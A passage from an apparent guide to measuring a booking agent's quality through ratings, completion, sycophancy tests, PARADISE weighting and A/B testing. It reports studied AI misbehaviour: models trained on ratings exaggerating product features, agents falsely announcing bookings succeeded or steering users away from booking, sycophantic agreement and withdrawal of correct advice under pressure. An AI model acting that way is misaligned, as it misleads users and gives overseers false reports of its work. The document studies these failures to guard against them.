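Ratings can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped expose the faulty GPT-4o update over its first weekend. OpenAI also learned from the incident how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

Ratings also give some indication of whether people will stay. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. The odds of staying were 7% lower when the share of thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher, and 8% higher when the share of hearts was higher by the same amount. These are only correlations, and people who like a product may both react more warmly and stay longer.

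If developers ignore users' ratings, the agent ends up reflecting the developers' own preferences. Han and colleagues point out that the experts who usually judge replies for training follow guidelines written by researchers, and may not share ordinary users' priorities. For example, the airline's staff know the fare rules well, so they may find a confirmation message tedious even if it reassures a first-time flyer.

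*Who's in Charge?* raises a related objection to overriding users for their own good. It argues that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs can disempower them even if it means well. The paper accepts that the higher ratings might partly reflect a genuine wish to hand over decisions. For example, a passenger who writes "just pick the best flight" may really want the agent to choose.

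Checking whether people still approve after they learn the outcome is a reasonable way to tell a genuine preference from a mistake.

### Asking again after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase had met the customer's needs. A larger language model gave the ratings in both cases.

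The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one copy or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The products' features were hidden, so people had to ask the assistant about them. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

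| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers' ratings of the two assistants at the end of the chat were nearly the same. A team choosing on those ratings could have picked the assistant whose customers were far more likely to regret their decisions.

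The method works because exaggerating doesn't change what a product can do, so it doesn't raise the rating from someone who knows the outcome. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In one example, Llama-2-7B, an older model, was trained on immediate ratings and then falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When a language model simulates the outcome during training, its input must leave out the assistant's claims, or it may treat them as true.

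The experiment suits the method unusually well because the requirement was clear, the outcome was easy to check, and participants weren't shopping for themselves. The airline's bookings are similar in that a passenger will eventually learn whether the ticket is for the right Friday. The airline could get some of the benefit immediately by showing the new booking, taken directly from the database, next to the rating buttons, so that passengers see the actual date when they rate the chat.

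In a survey after the flight, some passengers would be rating a delayed plane or a lost suitcase. If passengers are assigned to the two versions at random, those events should affect both versions' ratings about equally, making the comparison noisier without favouring either version.

Asking for ratings later helps less when people never discover the problem. Someone who adopted a false belief during a conversation may rate it just as highly a month later. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but a developer that measures it by how often people come back may still reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that affirmed them. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from individual replies, which makes them difficult to train on.

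### Testing for sycophancy separately

A sycophancy test checks whether an agent agrees with people when it shouldn't. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Most of these models are now old, but a team can run the same kind of test on any new version.

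General tests can miss sycophancy that an agent learned in one setting. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the models they had trained, and the scores were often the same as before training. This was true of the model that misled only 2% of users. Adding standard safety examples to the training data made some models look better on the tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

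The airline should therefore build its test from its own conversations. It could take 100 requests that the rules forbid and write two versions of each, one in which the passenger asks neutrally and one in which the passenger insists that the rules allow it and threatens to leave a bad rating. The agent can respond with more sympathy to the second passenger, but its decision and the rules it states should stay the same. If it states the rules correctly in 98 of the neutral chats and 90 of the insistent ones, pressure has lowered its accuracy by eight percentage points. Some of the test passengers should also be unusually trusting, because an agent may have learned to treat such passengers differently.

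### Filters and minimum standards

A team that wants to train on ratings can try to filter out harmful examples first. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the agent had behaved badly, whatever rating the user gave. This often helped, but no version of the filter was reliably best. In the booking setting, it could stop the agent from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the agent then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. The filter was a small 2024 model, and a stronger one might catch more.

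Han and colleagues suggest counting approval only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. In the refund example, a minimum quality of 7 would exclude the misleading reply however much passengers liked it. This works only if the quality score penalises the fault. *Who's in Charge?* tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over someone's judgment or decisions, with 32 replies generated for each. Picking the highest-scoring replies neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that took over someone's judgment or decisions. A minimum score from this model would therefore have offered little protection.

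### Using feedback to find problems

The safest use of ratings is to find problems, not to reward the agent. Suppose several passengers give a thumbs-down after the agent misstates a baggage rule. The team can read those chats, correct the prompt and add the case to its tests. It should then check whether the agent states the rule accurately, rather than whether the thumbs-down ratings stop, because they might also stop if the agent still got the rule wrong but apologised more politely.

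Ratings can also serve as an alarm. Han and colleagues propose using their predictor of hearts to block any new model that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness and accuracy. A drop in ratings is a good reason to investigate. Higher ratings alone shouldn't be enough to approve a release, because the version that kept saying goodbye would easily have passed that test.

This approach takes more work than training on ratings directly, because someone has to read the conversations, and it is slower to use the information about style that ratings contain. The airline can still use ratings to judge which of two equally accurate confirmations has the better tone. It shouldn't use them to decide whether the agent mentions a failure, because passengers who aren't told about the failure will probably give higher ratings.

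## Combining the measures when they disagree

The airline may now have four numbers for each version of its prompt, and different versions may do best on different measures. Reading the conversations where the measures disagree sometimes shows that one of them is wrong. In other cases, each measure is accurate but tracks something different, and the team has to decide how much each one should count.

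### How completion and satisfaction come apart

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents built on nine models on 74 web tasks. A language model played 44 invented people, rewriting each task in that person's words, answering the agent's questions and rating the result from 1 to 5. When the agent met every requirement, these simulated users gave the top rating 62.7% of the time and a 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. They gave the top rating 84.1% of the time when the agent received the original instruction unchanged and met every requirement.

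Failed tasks could also look finished. In 800 failed runs where the agent was supposed to change something on a website, the users believed 56% of the time that it had done the job. After they saw what had changed on the site, that share fell to 27%.

Li and colleagues looked for causes in 343 cases where an agent had completed an action when given the plain instruction but failed to complete it for a simulated user. In 138 of them, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent rightly stopped, so the completion check wrongly counted these cases as failures. In the other 205, the ratings were sometimes misleading. Users gave an average of 3.47 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it didn't. The gap is small and the users were simulated, but it is worrying that the ratings were higher when the agent misreported.

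The ratings also depended on what users could see. Expert users gave an average rating of 4.59 on productivity tasks, where the agents met only 31% of the requirements, but 3.11 on community tasks, where the agents met 73%. In the productivity tasks, the agents changed a website that the users hadn't yet inspected, while in the community tasks they produced an answer the users could read.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the task and the user's needs separately and, by design, doesn't combine the scores. A need counts only if the simulated user expressed it, for example by asking for a plainer explanation. Among 4,594 coding conversations in which the program passed its tests, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In one of these, the agent gave a correct numerical example but wrongly explained a step in the calculation.

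Task scores and needs scores differed most in customer service. Simulated customers who doubted themselves had the highest average task score of any type, 78.7 out of 100, and the lowest needs score, 37.1. They wanted the agent to check a fact against their account or order, but the agent could finish the request without doing so.

### Correlations across agents and across conversations

Two studies with real people seem to contradict each other about how closely completion and satisfaction are related. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked to one of seven voice agents for up to ten minutes. On tasks that used tools, the correlation between an agent's average progress and its average satisfaction rating was 0.87. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) examined about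 5,000 rated conversations with an Alexa assistant for recipes and home projects. Of the 39 conversation features tested, how far the user had got through the task had the strongest correlation with the rating, at 0.26.

Both results can be true because averaging removes most of the differences between individual people. Suppose completing a task adds one point to a passenger's rating, and everything else that affects ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If half of the tasks succeed, the correlation between completion and rating across conversations is 0.32. If we then compare five versions with completion rates from 30% to 70%, averaging 400 conversations for each, the random part of each average rating shrinks by a factor of 20. The correlation across the five averages is about 0.9, even though completing a task still adds one point.

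The high correlation also depends on how much the agents differ. If the five completion rates ranged only from 48% to 52%, it would be nearer 0.4. Similarly, the correlation between average scores for tasks and for needs across Deng and colleagues' 20 models is 0.72, but it falls to 0.32 without the two weakest models, which did badly on both. An airline comparing two prompts for the same model is comparing agents that differ little, so the lower correlations are more relevant to it.

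Even among Gan and colleagues' seven agents, higher completion didn't always come with higher satisfaction ratings. GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, yet their satisfaction ratings were 3.52 and 3.73 out of 6. With about 45 conversations each, the ratings are too close to say which agent people preferred, but GPT-4o-mini-audio's much higher completion clearly didn't make people much more satisfied. With only seven agents, the true correlation between completion and satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.98. Participants also had an on-screen panel that tracked their progress, which probably made their ratings depend more on completion than a passenger's would.

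In the Alexa study, people who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one. That difference is large, but ratings still varied widely within each group. When three outsiders rated 100 of the transcripts, their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other's but only 0.24 with the users' own. Much of what satisfied or dissatisfied people may not have been visible in the text.

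A change in who uses the agent can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In an experiment in *Mind the Style* (2026), people had to find an embassy with a chatbot's help, and frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less likely to succeed. If one version of the airline's agent attracted more of these people, its ratings could rise and its completion rate fall even if it served each person as well as before.

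### PARADISE

In the 1990s, Danieli and Gerbino faced the same problem as the airline with its long and short versions. They compared two spoken agents that gave train times. One asked callers to confirm details with a yes or no. The other included the details in its next question, so a caller it had misheard had to object. The first agent succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

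Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed using satisfaction ratings to set the weights. They define performance as:

performance = α × N(κ) − (*w*₁ × N(*c*₁) + *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) + …)

Here κ is kappa for the match between the details exchanged in the conversation and those the task required. Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the seconds elapsed. The weights α and *w* express how much each measure counts. N puts the measures on a common scale by converting each value to standard deviations above or below the average:

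N(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*) / standard deviation of *x*

The weights come from a linear regression, which finds the combination of measures that best predicts the users' survey ratings. The team drops measures that don't significantly improve the prediction and fits the regression again. The team can then use the regression to score new conversations without a survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 users, eight for each train agent:

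| Average per user | Agent A, asks for a yes or no | Agent B, confirms in passing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (ratings from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on repairs | 27 | 10.1 |

The regression gives kappa a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It drops the total number of utterances, which is almost perfectly correlated with repairs. Agent A is 0.24 standard deviations above the average on kappa and 0.69 above it on repairs, so its score is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. Agent B is the same distances below the average on both, so it scores 0.44. Agent B therefore scores higher, although it succeeds less often. With so few users, the difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* < 0.07).

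The data are hypothetical, so the result is not evidence of which kind of confirmation real callers prefer. It does show how much the outcome depends on choices made before the regression, such as what to count as a repair. In the paper's sample conversation, agent A's later questions to confirm each city count as repairs, even when the caller answers yes. Counting repairs this way would penalise the airline's long version for its confirmation step, which prevents errors.

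The formula also lets a gain on any measure offset a loss on any other. With these weights, 12 fewer repair utterances would offset a fall in kappa from 0.90 to about 0.22. An airline would be unlikely to accept that many wrong tickets in exchange for shorter chats.

### Weights fitted to real conversations

Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), applied the method to TOOT, which gave train times by telephone. Twenty people each did four tasks. Half of them could tell TOOT to change how it asked questions and confirmed answers, and they succeeded in 80% of their tasks, compared with 55% for the others. The best fit to the 80 conversations was:

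satisfaction = 0.45 × N(speech recognition) + 0.33 × N(task success) − 0.14 × N(elapsed time)

These three measures explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Time had less than half the weight of success, which challenged the common assumption at the time that efficiency was central. But the weight on speech recognition is partly a product of the survey, because one of the eight questions behind the satisfaction score asked whether the system had understood the caller.

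A team can't simply reuse such weights. Recognition errors dominated in 1999, while only 8.7% of the dissatisfied people in Gan and colleagues' study complained of them. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a later test of PARADISE on three systems. Weights fitted to 90% of the conversations explained 50% of the variation in satisfaction in the other 10%, but weights fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variation among experienced users of one system. One possible reason is that an expert may consider a request resolved with less information than a novice needs (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*). For the airline, weights learned from first-time flyers might fail for frequent flyers.

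A combined score still needs testing on new data, even when it uses more measures and modern statistics. Gan and colleagues fitted weights to 100 test items to predict how satisfied people would be with a voice agent. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ratings, but each calculation included six agents used in the fit. For pairs of agents not used in the fit, the weighted items correctly predicted which agent people preferred in 88% of cases, compared with 83% for the same items without fitted weights.

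### What the weights inherit from the ratings

A regression on satisfaction can only measure what satisfies people when they give the rating, so errors they can't see get little or no weight.

Suppose the airline has 1,000 rated chats of three kinds:

| What happened | Chats | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the request and announces it | 900 | 4.5 |
| The agent fails and admits it | 50 | 2.0 |
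| The agent fails and announces success | 50 | 4.3 |

The team fits a regression that predicts the rating from two measures, whether the agent completed the request and whether it announced success. Among the failures, announcing success raises the rating by 2.3 points. Among the chats where the agent announces success, completing the request raises it by 0.2. Those differences are the fitted weights, so announcing success would count more than ten times as much as achieving it. Leaving out the announcement wouldn't solve this, because completion would then get a weight of 1.35, about half what it would get if the agent admitted every failure.

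Ratings given after passengers know the outcome would reduce this problem, but in the formula, enough pleasant chats could still outweigh a passenger's lost ticket. PARADISE is therefore more useful for finding what annoys people than for choosing which version to release. If repairs predict low ratings, the airline should look for ways to avoid repairs.

### Three ways to choose a version

Sometimes a better version does well on both measures, so there is no need to choose between them. In one of Deng and colleagues' travel tasks, the user wanted to keep a rental car provisional. Gemini 3.7 recorded the choice anyway, and got full marks for the task but none for the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation before completing the task, and got full marks for both.

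When no such version exists, a team can combine the measures in three ways. It can use a weighted sum to give each version a single score. It can use gates with one target, rejecting every version that misses a minimum and then picking the best of the rest on a single measure. Or it can make a table of undominated versions, leaving out only those that another version beats or equals on every measure and beats on at least one, and let people make the final choice.

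Suppose the airline tests five versions. The terse version waits for confirmation, like the long one, but uses few words. The cheerful version sounds warm and always announces good news. Wait time is the 95th percentile of time to first useful content.

| Version | Quality score (0–100) | Tasks completed | Satisfied passengers | Wait | Chats with a false statement, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
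| Current | 77 | 81% | 79% | 10 s | 12 |
| Short | 78 | 82% | 84% | 6 s | 9 |
| Long | 84 | 91% | 79% | 14 s | 3 |
| Terse | 81 | 89% | 80% | 9 s | 5 |
| Cheerful | 88 | 84% | 91% | 10 s | 30 |

For the weighted sum, the team adds the first three columns and subtracts one point for each second of waiting. The cheerful version wins with 253 points. The terse version gets 241, the long one 240, the short one 238 and the current one 227.

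The team sets three gates, which are a quality score of at least 75, a wait of at most 12 seconds, and at most 10 chats per 1,000 with a false statement. The current and cheerful versions make too many false statements, and the long version is too slow. The short and terse versions pass all three gates. The team chooses the terse version because completion is the target, and its completion rate is 89%, compared with 82% for the short version.

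The table of undominated versions excludes only the current version, because the short version beats it in every column, so somebody still has to choose among the other four.

The cheerful version won the weighted sum partly because the sum didn't count false statements. If the team subtracts one point for each false statement, the long version wins with 237, one point ahead of the terse version, and the cheerful version falls to second to last. If the team leaves false statements out but counts completion three times, the long version beats the cheerful one by a point. Anyone who can adjust the weights after seeing the scores can make any of several versions win.

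A weighted sum suits measures that trade off at a known rate. If a failed request leads to a phone call that costs the airline $8, and the agent's extra lookups cost a few cents per chat, it makes sense to add the two costs. A sum also suits an automated search through hundreds of prompts, which needs a single number, but the search will raise whichever part of the sum is easiest to improve. Overlap between measures is also a problem. Quality and satisfaction both reward a pleasant tone, so the sum counts it twice. Converting the measures to standard deviations, as PARADISE does, makes the trade-offs harder to see. For example, adding one very slow version to the comparison increases the spread of waiting times, so each second counts for less in the sum.

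Gates suit a release decision in which some failures are unacceptable whatever else improves. Their weakness is that a narrow miss on one measure rules out a version, however well it does on the others. In the example, the long version completed the most tasks but lost because it was two seconds over the limit, so the team needs a reason for choosing 12 seconds rather than 15. Chance can also decide whether a version close to a limit passes. The short version passed with false statements in 9 of 1,000 chats, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17 per 1,000. Each extra gate also makes it more likely that a good version fails by chance. If a good version has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent gates, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

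A table of undominated versions suits an early comparison, before people have agreed on what matters. It works best with few measures. If two versions are equally good and chance alone decides which does better on each measure, one will beat the other on all five measures only one time in 16. With ten measures, this would happen about one time in 500, so almost every version would stay in the table.

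With two measures, the table can quickly narrow a large field. On Deng and colleagues' averages across domains, only two of the 20 models are undominated: Claude Opus 5.5, which leads on tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, which leads on needs. In customer service alone, both of these models are dominated, and the undominated ones are Gemini 3.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. An airline that used the overall averages to narrow the field would have excluded all three. The needs scores also warrant some caution, because an OpenAI model did most of the grading and OpenAI's models took the first four places.

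For most teams, a sensible order is to remove any version that is worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, apply a few pass/fail limits, and then compare the remaining versions on one main measure. If their completion rates are too close to separate, satisfaction and quality can break the tie.

### Targets and gates for four kinds of agent

The right target depends on what the user comes for and on which failures they can't see.

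| Use | Target | Gates | Watch, but don't reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Requests resolved, including correct refusals | Few corrupt successes, failures reported, a limit on slow waits | Ratings at the end of the chat |
| Coding | Hidden tests passed after the last revision | Explanations match the code, the user's stated limits respected, obstacles reported | Thumbs-ups, length of explanations |
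| Advice | Experts' score for the final recommendation | Facts correct, necessary questions asked, a sycophancy test passed | Ratings, number of points covered |
| Voice | Requests resolved | Limits on silence, interruptions and the length of spoken turns, few corrupt successes | Ratings of how natural the voice sounds |

In customer service, completion is a good target because most people come to get something done, but the check has to cover how the conversation ends. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, 17 of the 20 models correctly reinstated a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, when the policy was to close the case. Customers who ask for reasons are a good test of this, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded with only 72.0% of them, compared with 94.7% of self-doubting customers. The airline should also allow for the possibility that tone affects completion as well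 as ratings. In *Mind the Style*, people who talked to a friendly chatbot found the embassy more often than those who talked to a blunt one.

If a version completes more requests but satisfaction falls by several points, someone should read the chats before release. The agent may have honestly told users about a fare difference they disliked, or it may have asked the same question three times.

For coding agents, tests make the best target because they take little effort to run and their results are hard to dispute. They need to run again after every change the user asks for. In one of Deng and colleagues' conversations, the user asked Claude Fable 5.1 to tidy up its code, and the new version left out an argument that a function needed. In another, the same model found and fixed a counting error after the user doubted the reasoning. An agent that avoids follow-up requests would not have dropped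 the argument, but it would have left the counting error in place.

Explanations need their own minimum standard, because people who can't read code well depend on them most. Among conversations that passed the tests, 22.3% had an unmet need when the simulated user was a professional who wanted detailed, typed code, compared with 66.7% when the user wanted plain language. A team that serves beginners may want to make explanation quality its target and treat passing the tests as a minimum requirement.

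Advice has no finished task to count, and checking whether the agent met the user's requests is a poor substitute. In one financial case, a simulated client objected to GPT-6 Astra's answer about hedging without offering new facts, and Astra withdrew it. Its score against the experts' rubric fell from 64.8 to 53.4, while its score for meeting the client's needs was perfect. Across all the models, 17 answers to that question first matched the rubric, and the models withdrew 16 of them after the objection. An adviser who gives way to any objection isn't much use, though the experts' answer may not be the only defensible one.

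Counting how many points the agent covers is also risky. Some of the financial criteria could be met by a point made anywhere in the conversation. Simulated clients with a persona asked more follow-up questions than neutral ones, so their conversations scored higher even when the final recommendation was no better. The experts' score should therefore apply to the advice the client is left with.

The minimum requirement for asking questions matters most in health, because patients can't tell an agent to ask about something they don't know is important. GPT-6 Sol met 98.5% of the needs that simulated patients expressed but covered only 41.0% of what a consultation should ask about.

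For voice agents, complaints are a poor guide to what to target. In Gan and colleagues' study, 42.8% of dissatisfied people mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking, more than any other fault, and 23.7% mentioned a failed task. But across conversations, ratings of naturalness correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.63, compared with 0.78 for ratings of how effectively the agent helped. People easily notice an unnatural voice but forgive it if the agent helps them. They also seem to forgive some delay, since the agent with the highest satisfaction drew the most complaints about slowness.

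The volunteers were calm and paid by the minute, so the airline shouldn't take their patience as a reason to drop the limit on silence. The airline also needs a limit on message length, because a caller can't skim. At 150 words a minute, an 80-word confirmation takes 32 seconds to hear. The date, flight and fare difference, which a caller most needs to check, fit into 15 words and take 6 seconds.

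## Running a live comparison and deciding

Tests before release can remove weak versions, but the airline still has to find out what passengers do with the ones that remain. An A/B test assigns users to two versions at random, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the versions. Language models can't replace the users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) reanalysed an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy and found that raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect found in people. Calibrating the outputs closed the gap, but calibration requires human data and further assumptions.

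The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the target, the gates and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Calculate how many conversations are needed to detect that difference, and fix the length of the test.
3. Assign each user at random to one version and keep them on it.
4. Count every conversation, including abandoned ones.
5. After the test, read a sample of transcripts without knowing which version produced them.
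6. Apply the rule from step 1.

### Writing the rule first

Most changes don't improve the measure they were meant to improve. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested did. They also quote an estimate that about 10% of Google's experiments in 2009 led to business changes.

Rates like these affect how much a team can trust a win. Suppose one prompt change in ten really helps, the test detects a real improvement 80% of the time, and a useless change looks like a significant improvement 2.5% of the time. A thousand tests then produce 80 real wins and about 22 false ones, so more than a fifth of the wins are false. If the team chooses its metric after seeing the results, the false share will be higher.

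At Spotify, a written decision rule gives each measure a role. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe four:

| Role | What the test has to establish | Example for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The new version is better | Requests resolved |
| Guardrail | The new version is not worse by more than a set margin | Requests passed to staff |
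| Deterioration | Whether there is evidence of harm | All of the above, and server errors |
| Quality | The experiment itself worked | Equal numbers of passengers in each group |

Guardrails need a margin because a small test can easily show "no significant drop" even when the new version is worse. With 500 conversations per version, a fall in completion from 70% to 66% would go undetected nearly three times in four. A guardrail test requires evidence that any drop is smaller than the margin. If the margin is one percentage point, the whole confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) has to lie above minus one point.

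Suppose the airline already uses the long version and is thinking of switching to the short one. It will switch if the short version resolves more requests and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero. It also requires that at most 2% of completed requests end in the wrong booking and that slow waits stay within the usual limit. It plans the test around a gain of two percentage points because it doesn't think a smaller gain would justify a longer test.

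### Assigning passengers and counting their chats

The software can turn each passenger's account number into a fixed random-looking number and use that to pick the version, so the passenger gets the same one on every visit. In a live test of coding agents, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, instead assigned a version to each conversation separately. Most of their users contributed only one session, so few saw both versions. Mixing versions is riskier for the airline because a passenger used to confirming every change may type a rough request to the short version and expect a question before anything happens.

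Two chats with the same passenger tend to have similar results, so they contain less information than two chats with different passengers. If passengers average *m* chats each and the correlation between one passenger's chats is *r*, the test needs roughly 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many conversations. With 1.5 chats each and a correlation of 0.2, the test needs roughly 10% more conversations.

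Users also have to be randomly assigned to new groups for each test, which spreads those still affected by an earlier test evenly over both versions. Some companies instead reuse the same groups for one experiment after another. Kohavi and colleagues found that the effects of one test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, lasted into the third week after the test ended. After a bug gave one group of users a very bad experience, that group had not fully recovered three months later.

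Before looking at any results, the team should check the group sizes. If 20,000 passengers were meant to be split evenly but the groups contain 10,300 and 9,700, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 40,000 tests. The likely cause is a fault in the assignment or the logs, and the results are unusable until someone finds it. The check should count passengers rather than chats, because a confusing version can cause extra chats. The team can also run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these tests should show a significant difference, and a higher rate suggests a fault.

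Logging errors can also bias a comparison toward one version. In another Bing experiment, extra code slightly delayed the page after each click, and recorded clicks went up even though people weren't clicking more. Some browsers, especially Safari, often lost the record of a click when the user left the page, and the delay gave the record time to arrive. If the airline's chat window reports completed requests from the passenger's browser, a slower version could appear to complete more requests for the same reason. Counting completed requests in the booking database avoids this problem.

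### How many conversations

For two completion rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed per version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the test's power, at 80%. To detect a rise from 70% to 72%, the airline needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2016) / 0.0004, or about 8,070 conversations per version. Detecting a rise from 70% to 71% takes about 32,600, roughly four times as many.

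Comparing ratings takes far more traffic than comparing completion. Detecting a rise in the thumbs-up share from 60% to 62% takes about 9,320 ratings per version. If passengers rate 1% of chats, that requires about 932,000 chats per version. At 1,430 chats a day split between the two versions, the completion test could finish in under two weeks, while the ratings test would take more than three and a half years.

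One way to stretch scarce ratings is to predict the missing ones. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues had 36,000 sessions with the coding agent OpenHands, of which about 5% were rated. They trained a model to predict a session's rating from features such as the user's mood and whether the agent saved its code. Their estimate of average satisfaction is:

average actual rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

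The subtraction cancels constant errors in the predictions, such as always predicting half a star too much, because they appear in both averages. The weight *λ* is small when the predictions are poor. The method still assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, which can fail when some users are more likely to leave ratings than others. Here the rated sessions contained more user messages, though other differences were small.

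The paper reports that this narrowed intervals by about 40% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the predictions' correlation with the real ratings, which was only 0.29. At that correlation, the method should narrow an interval by about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have predicted some of the ratings it was trained on, which would make the intervals too narrow. The 40% figure is therefore not a good reason for an airline to plan a smaller test.

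### Waiting until the end

Early results vary widely. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that in a 21-day test of two identical versions, the first day's difference has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected at the end. The running average then drifts back towards zero, which looks like a trend. They show a four-day climb that a team could have mistaken for users coming to like a feature, although both groups had the same version.

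Stopping a test as soon as the difference becomes significant makes false wins more likely. If a change has no effect, checking the results ten times at even intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. The team can still stop early because of harm, such as a run of wrong cancellations, but not to declare a win. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checks, but the team has to choose one before the test starts.

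A test should also cover whole weeks, because weekday and weekend passengers differ. The airline therefore runs its test for two weeks. At 1,430 chats a day, that gives about 10,000 conversations per version, which is enough to cover the 10% allowance for repeat passengers.

A novelty effect is an early gain that fades once a change is no longer new. A primacy effect is the opposite, an early loss that shrinks as people get used to the change. The team can look for both by analysing new users separately, since they have no old habits. Such effects were rare at Microsoft, and Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment in which they changed a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. Most passengers use a booking agent only a few times a year, so the team will learn little about their habits from two weeks of data.

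### Many measures at once

Comparing two identical versions on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% significance threshold, gives a 64% chance of at least one significant difference. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, but whether that is right depends on the rule for releasing a version. If success on any one of three measures would justify a release, each needs a stricter threshold of 1.7%. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrails' thresholds can stay at 5% if a version has to pass every guardrail, because adding another required test can't make a bad version easier to release.

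But each extra guardrail, like each extra gate, is another chance for a good version to fail. With one target and four guardrails, the team can keep a good version's overall chance of passing at 80% or more by limiting each test's chance of wrongly failing it to 4%. The target test then needs about 14,200 conversations per version instead of 8,070. Using fewer guardrails would reduce that number.

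A test at Google Labs had most of these difficulties. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed an agent that designs app screens so that it first proposed three visual directions and picked one at random. The test covered 3.39 million tasks over 54 days, but users left only 6,112 ratings. Thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 screens fell by 14.6%, with an interval from a 32.8% fall to a 3.5% rise. Users asked for corrections at almost the same rate with both versions, although interim results after nine days had suggested an increase.

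Three of the 17 measures for the whole period had intervals that excluded zero, and all three were unfavourable. Fewer tasks finished within 100 seconds, the server produced more errors, and there were 1.3% fewer daily active users. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 17 measures, and none of the three would pass if the team divided the 5% threshold by 17. The slowdown is still believable, since the new version does extra work before it starts on the screen. The difference in active users has no equally obvious explanation, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had left or the groups had been uneven.

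An offline score applies only to the exact version that was tested. In the idea's best offline test, varying only the images won 42.8% of a judge model's comparisons and lost 32.3%. But the live version used different settings, and at those settings the old agent had done slightly better in the judge's comparisons, both for images and for colour themes.

Midway through the test, Google also replaced the model behind both versions. Server errors in the unchanged group fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, a far larger change than the one under test. Both versions have to run at the same time, because a team that had compared the weeks before and after a release could have credited its new prompt with that improvement.

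### The Bing fault

A bug in a Bing experiment once showed people very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement on both measures. People searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these now looked relevant by comparison.

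The researchers split the total into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of the experiment fixes the number of users. Fewer queries per session is an improvement if people are finding what they want faster. Sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, and Bing made that metric a key part of its target. The total number of queries doesn't show whether a person came back willingly or had to try again.

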